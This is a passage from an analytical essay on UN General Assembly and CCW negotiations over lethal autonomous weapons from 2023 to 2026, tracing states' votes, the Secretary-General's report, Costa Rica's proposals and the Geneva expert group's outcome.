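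Belousov's most distinctive argument was that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators, make errors less likely and remove risks that come from the "human factor". He mentioned defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines, and complained that the draft discussed only dangers. If he is right about accuracy, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. He referred to presentations in Geneva that had used "concrete examples", but he described none of them, so the committee had little to judge the claim by.

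The draft was also less one-sided than he suggested. Its second paragraph recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians, although it refers to technology in general and mentions no benefit of autonomous weapons specifically. South Korea, which also wanted a more balanced treatment of benefits and risks, voted yes.

The Egyptian delegate replied that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical, so it must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) took its headline from this reply. The argument does not refute Russia's claim about accuracy, because Egypt's position would be the same if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The disagreement would then be about whether a lower error rate is enough.

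### The missing definition and the exclusive events

Iran abstained partly because the draft does not define lethal autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Turkey and India objected that the draft repeatedly omits the word "lethal", although the Geneva group had always discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems. China said the draft confused two different concepts. Israel expected a wider debate to slow progress. Turkey worried about civilian research, since the same sensors, robotics and artificial intelligence have peaceful uses. It also warned that a treaty without an agreed definition "might be open to abuse".

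They were right that the word "lethal" is missing from several preambular paragraphs and from the statement of urgent need, except in the name of the Geneva group. But it appears in the title, in the request for governments' views and in the new agenda item. A vague term would be a serious defect in a treaty, because states need to know which weapons they are giving up. It does much less harm in a request for opinions, which binds nobody and lets each government propose a definition. The Geneva group had also worked for years without a definition.

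India added that the draft used concepts on which there was no agreement, such as "regional stability". This explains its vote against the paragraph on arms races and stability, which contains that phrase. India believed that the expert group first needed common understandings and that a broader text in New York would not help it reach them.

Iran's delegate also refused to support a reference to "an event that intentionally excludes certain member States", without naming the event, and thought that a global document should not mention regional meetings. The objection has some merit, because if the Assembly praises meetings that only some governments could attend, the others may later find the conclusions cited against them. But the paragraph acknowledges the meetings' contribution without adopting any of their conclusions, so the practical risk was small.

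He also thought human rights belonged in other UN forums, and Russia complained of an undue focus on human rights and ethics. But governments can use these weapons in policing as well as in war, as Caribbean states had stressed, and human rights law is the main law that applies to policing. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF 2023) had given human rights and ethics as its first reason for taking the subject to the Assembly.

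### South Africa's objection to the cost

South Africa voted for the draft but abstained on the request for a report, as did the Republic of the Congo, Lesotho and Namibia. Of the four, only South Africa explained its abstention. Its delegate said that the CCW's parties had already given their views in Geneva, and that he understood collecting them again would have a "substantial" effect on the UN budget.

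The cost was $147,400, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Urge Efficient Financial Management, Avoiding Duplicate Processes*. That is little for an organisation of 193 states, though more than twice the $60,400 the Secretariat wanted for a resolution seeking governments' views on nuclear disarmament verification. South Africa was partly right about duplication, because many of the replies would come from governments that had argued about the subject in Geneva for years. The request offered more to governments outside the CCW, whose views nobody had collected in the same way.

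Costa Rica took the general problem of overlapping processes seriously. When the Fifth Committee discussed the budget, Uruguay, speaking also for Costa Rica and twelve other Latin American states, criticised the First Committee for creating them. It gave the example of two rival resolutions on outer space that would together cost $4.84 million. Uruguay did not mention autonomous weapons, on which there was only one draft.

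### Supporters who opposed treaty talks

Stop Killer Robots read the 164 votes as evidence of a "widespread desire" to move towards new international law. Many of the 164 governments did want new law, but the explanations of vote show that a government could support the draft while opposing the treaty Costa Rica wanted.

The United States opposed both treaty talks at that time and a process parallel to the work in Geneva. It hoped the Secretary-General's report would take "a pragmatic perspective on opportunities for progress by consensus". Australia's delegate likewise said the time was "not yet right" for treaty negotiations, opposed parallel processes that would harm the Geneva work, and expected the report to give that work more impetus. Both countries preferred the draft articles on existing law that they and five allies had submitted in March.

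Japan, Poland and South Korea also explained their yes votes, and all three wanted Geneva to remain the main forum. Poland was satisfied that the draft tied the subject to the expert group. South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline", although the draft left out the Secretary-General's target of 2026.

Three of the eleven supporters who spoke favoured new prohibitions but disagreed on where to negotiate them. Argentina recalled the protocol it had proposed within the CCW, and Pakistan also wanted a new CCW protocol. Egypt wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military uses of AI under UN auspices, and suggested continuing the discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission.

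China abstained, but it told the committee that it supported negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had agreed on what such weapons are. China was closer to Costa Rica's position on the principle of a treaty than the United States was, even though the United States voted for the resolution.

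## The Secretary-General's report and the talks up to the end of 2026

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office wrote to every government to ask for the views the Assembly wanted. The Secretary-General's report, A/79/88, came out on 6 August, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024).

Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 91 replies, 58 of them from states and groups of states. Because some governments replied jointly, those 58 represent more than 73 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The printed report contains fewer replies because the United Nations included only those received by 25 May and promised to post later ones online. It has 46 from states and groups of states, including one from the European Union, and 29 from the ICRC and civil society.

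The request was meant to reach governments that had no say in Geneva. Some of them replied, including Egypt, which has signed the CCW but not ratified it, and Kiribati. The printed replies include none from members of the Caribbean Community, although some may have sent theirs later. Their absence gives some support to South Africa's complaint that the exercise would duplicate the Geneva talks.

### What governments told the Secretary-General

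The report's summary refers to "many States" and "several States" without naming them, so it is hard to count how many governments held each position. Governments agreed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. Many also backed a "two-tier approach", the same mix of prohibition and regulation as in the joint statement of October 2022. The term obscures a disagreement, because governments that want no new law regard the prohibitions as existing law, while Costa Rica and its partners wanted to write them into a treaty.

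The replies were divided over a treaty much as the delegations had been in November 2023. Several governments wanted negotiations, several thought existing law was enough, and others would have accepted either a binding or a political text. Many wanted to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control. The summary records less support, from "several" states, for a ban on weapons designed to target people. It also lists possible benefits of autonomous weapons, of the kind that Russia had said was missing from the resolution.

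China again wanted states to agree on definitions before any ban, and again warned against taking the subject to other forums. But it acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing law was adequate.

António Guterres gave his own conclusions in the last part of the report. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The Assembly had asked him only to report the views he received, but he added recommendations. He encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject, suggested that states hold informal consultations, and urged those outside the CCW to observe its expert group and consider joining the convention. He did not ask the Assembly to open negotiations itself.

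### What Costa Rica proposed

Costa Rica's reply, dated 24 May 2024, is also the clearest evidence of its part in the resolution. In it, the government wrote of its "active participation in the core group that initiated" Resolution 78/241, whereas André had announced only a joint initiative. But the reply is Costa Rica's account of its own role, and it does not identify the group's other members or describe what Costa Rica did.

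The government called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons whose critical functions lack meaningful human control. The ban would cover systems with functions that people cannot predict, explain, anticipate, understand or track. For the remaining weapons it wanted rules under which:

- users can adjust the targets as the surroundings change, restrict the system's autonomy and switch it off;
- the law limits which targets a system may select, and takes account of time and place;
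- investigators can explain afterwards why a system acted as it did and trace the decision to a person.

Costa Rica's proposed prohibition depends on the degree of human control, not on who the target is. The ICRC and the Port of Spain declaration had called for a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but Costa Rica did not propose one. It might well support such a ban, given its objection to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.

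Much of Costa Rica's reply concerns crime, which also worried the Caribbean governments. Costa Rica feared that drug traffickers would use autonomous weapons to protect shipments, control territory and attack the police, and that hackers would take over weapons belonging to others.

Costa Rica also joined thirteen other states, among them Chile, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, in a reply promoting the draft Protocol VI to the CCW. The draft would ban weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, at every stage from design to use. Costa Rica had not given up on the CCW but did not want to depend on it, so its own reply asked for a mandate to negotiate "within the framework of the United Nations", which is broad enough to include New York as well as Geneva.

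### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for the suggested informal consultations to be held in New York, where states outside the CCW could take part on equal terms with its members.

At the 2025 consultations, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva expert group, explained how the group was using its first three-year mandate. He noted that the Secretary-General's report and the Pact for the Future, adopted at a UN summit in September 2024, both called on the group to deliver results as soon as possible. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands published his speech as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

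The Assembly's next resolution, 80/57 of 2025, was aimed at future negotiations. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The yes votes had hardly changed from the year before, but the no votes had doubled and the abstentions had halved.

Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan-Valverde, addressed the First Committee twice in October 2025. On 8 October she said time was "running out to adopt a legally binding instrument" on weapons that attack without meaningful human control (Chan-Valverde, 2025, *First Committee General Debate*). On 23 October she called for binding instruments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and for strict export controls on civilian technology that armed forces can adapt. She said decisions on lethal force "must never be delegated to algorithms" (Chan-Valverde, 2025, *First Committee, Conventional Weapons*).

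These speeches show that Costa Rica still wanted a treaty, but they contain little about how to get one. Neither mentions the Assembly's resolutions or the expert group in Geneva. Autonomous weapons took up only a small part of each, as in André's speech two years earlier. Chan-Valverde said more about explosive weapons in populated areas, the subject of a conference that Costa Rica was about to host in San José.

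### The draft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a draft that called on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number of supporters. A draft becomes a resolution only when the full Assembly adopts it, usually in December.

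The total was almost the same as in the committee in November 2023, but some of the opponents had changed. Russia and Belarus voted no both times, and China abstained both times. The United States switched from yes to no, and Israel and North Korea switched from abstaining to no. India, Mali and Niger, which had voted no in 2023, no longer did.

The new draft called for negotiations, which the United States had opposed even when it voted yes in 2023. The US government's fullest recent explanation is a working paper of 4 November 2026 for the Geneva talks, summarised by 日本時事新聞. In it, the government argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification.

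In 2023 the sponsors cautiously avoided any call for negotiations. Including one in 2026 lost them the support of the United States but hardly any votes overall. Even so, not all of the 163 supported a treaty. An "instrument" need not be legally binding, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports far fewer supporters of a binding one midway through the Geneva conference three weeks later. Part of the gap arises because the CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members.

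### The text agreed in Geneva

The expert group had been working since 2024 under the mandate of November 2023. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW reproduces that mandate in full. The group was to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and consider "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", which allowed for a treaty but did not commit the parties to one. The parties wanted the work finished "preferably before the end of 2025".

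The group missed that date. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, known as the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). But the parties' annual meeting that November lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and dealt with little beyond the arrangements for 2026. The regional groups had struggled to find a chair for the meeting. Costa Rica is not listed among the parties that took part, although it had co-signed two working papers for the meeting, one with Austria, Mexico and seven other states.

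The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. States had argued for more than a decade about how to describe these weapons. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing themselves.

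How much the description covers depends heavily on the word "specific". According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the word on record on the last day. If soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets. If they give the weapon only a class of targets, such as any armoured vehicle in an area, and it picks among them, the description covers the weapon. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a manufacturer could not escape the description by giving a weapon another main purpose.

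The agreed measures resemble the rules Costa Rica proposed in 2024. Under them, states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, keep a responsible human chain of command, and be able to deactivate a system where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

Agreement on prohibitions was much more limited. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC pointed out that the group had done little more than confirm general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons, which Costa Rica also wanted, had wide support but was left out of the final text. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting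 Parties to the Convention*, another machine transcript.

Some governments accepted the text only on the understanding that it committed them to nothing new. Turkey declared that "must" in the text referred to obligations a state already had, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. Russia still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria, by contrast, wanted the parties to use the elements agreed by consensus as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

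### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties had to choose between these positions at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the preparatory meeting that Guterres and the ICRC's president considered the conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) records her message and Russia's objection to political statements by observer organisations.

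That procedural dispute grew. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributed this to Russia, which he said had blocked the opening over the European Union's right to speak. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes him. The final document does not identify the objectors, according to 日本時事新聞, which set out the competing plans for the expert group:

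| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Mexico and five others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

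Costa Rica did not sign the second plan, although six of its seven signatories had co-signed the smaller working paper with Costa Rica a year earlier. The missing signature is weak evidence that Costa Rica's policy had changed.

The group's previous task was to list elements for an instrument. Under the decision, it must now write the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Any party can still block that recommendation in 2028.

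Supporters of a treaty had to accept weaker wording. Rauf said that states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, not to "negotiate" one, and that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker outcome to Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points to both Russia and the United States. The US working paper supports CNA's account, since the United States had openly argued against a binding text.

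The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but was encouraged by the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations. The conference ended any realistic hope of a treaty by the end of 2026, as Guterres had wanted, because the group's next report was not due until 2028.

### Whether the Assembly moved the Geneva talks

After the Assembly took up the subject in 2023, the Geneva group received a more concrete mandate, agreed on a text and then received a mandate to write an instrument. This is the sequence one would expect if pressure from New York had worked, but the talks could also have advanced for other reasons.

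The best evidence that the resolution influenced the Geneva talks is In den Bosch's speech in New York. The chair of the Geneva group cited the Secretary-General's report, which existed only because of Resolution 78/241, among the calls for a quick result. Several governments had also hoped that the group would use the report as a resource. Opponents of a treaty may also have wanted to keep the Geneva talks productive so that the issue would not move to a rival forum. This is an inference from Russia's statement to the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Russia had preferred Geneva even before the Assembly adopted any resolution on the subject.

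The dates weaken the case that the Assembly influenced the Geneva talks. In November 2023, before the full Assembly had voted and months before the report appeared, the parties set a target of finishing by the end of 2025. Guterres's appeal for speed therefore repeated a goal they already had, and the group missed it. When In den Bosch described to the preparatory meeting how the group had reached agreement, he credited the rolling text, his informal consultations and the flexibility of delegations, and did not mention the Assembly's resolutions.

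The October 2026 vote is a more direct test of influence, because the committee asked the CCW's parties for something specific. Three weeks later, the parties declined to start negotiations. The main opponents in Geneva were the United States and Russia, two of the five states that had voted no in the committee. The two-year extension is also weak evidence of influence, since Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Turkey had all already spoken of a new mandate in September.
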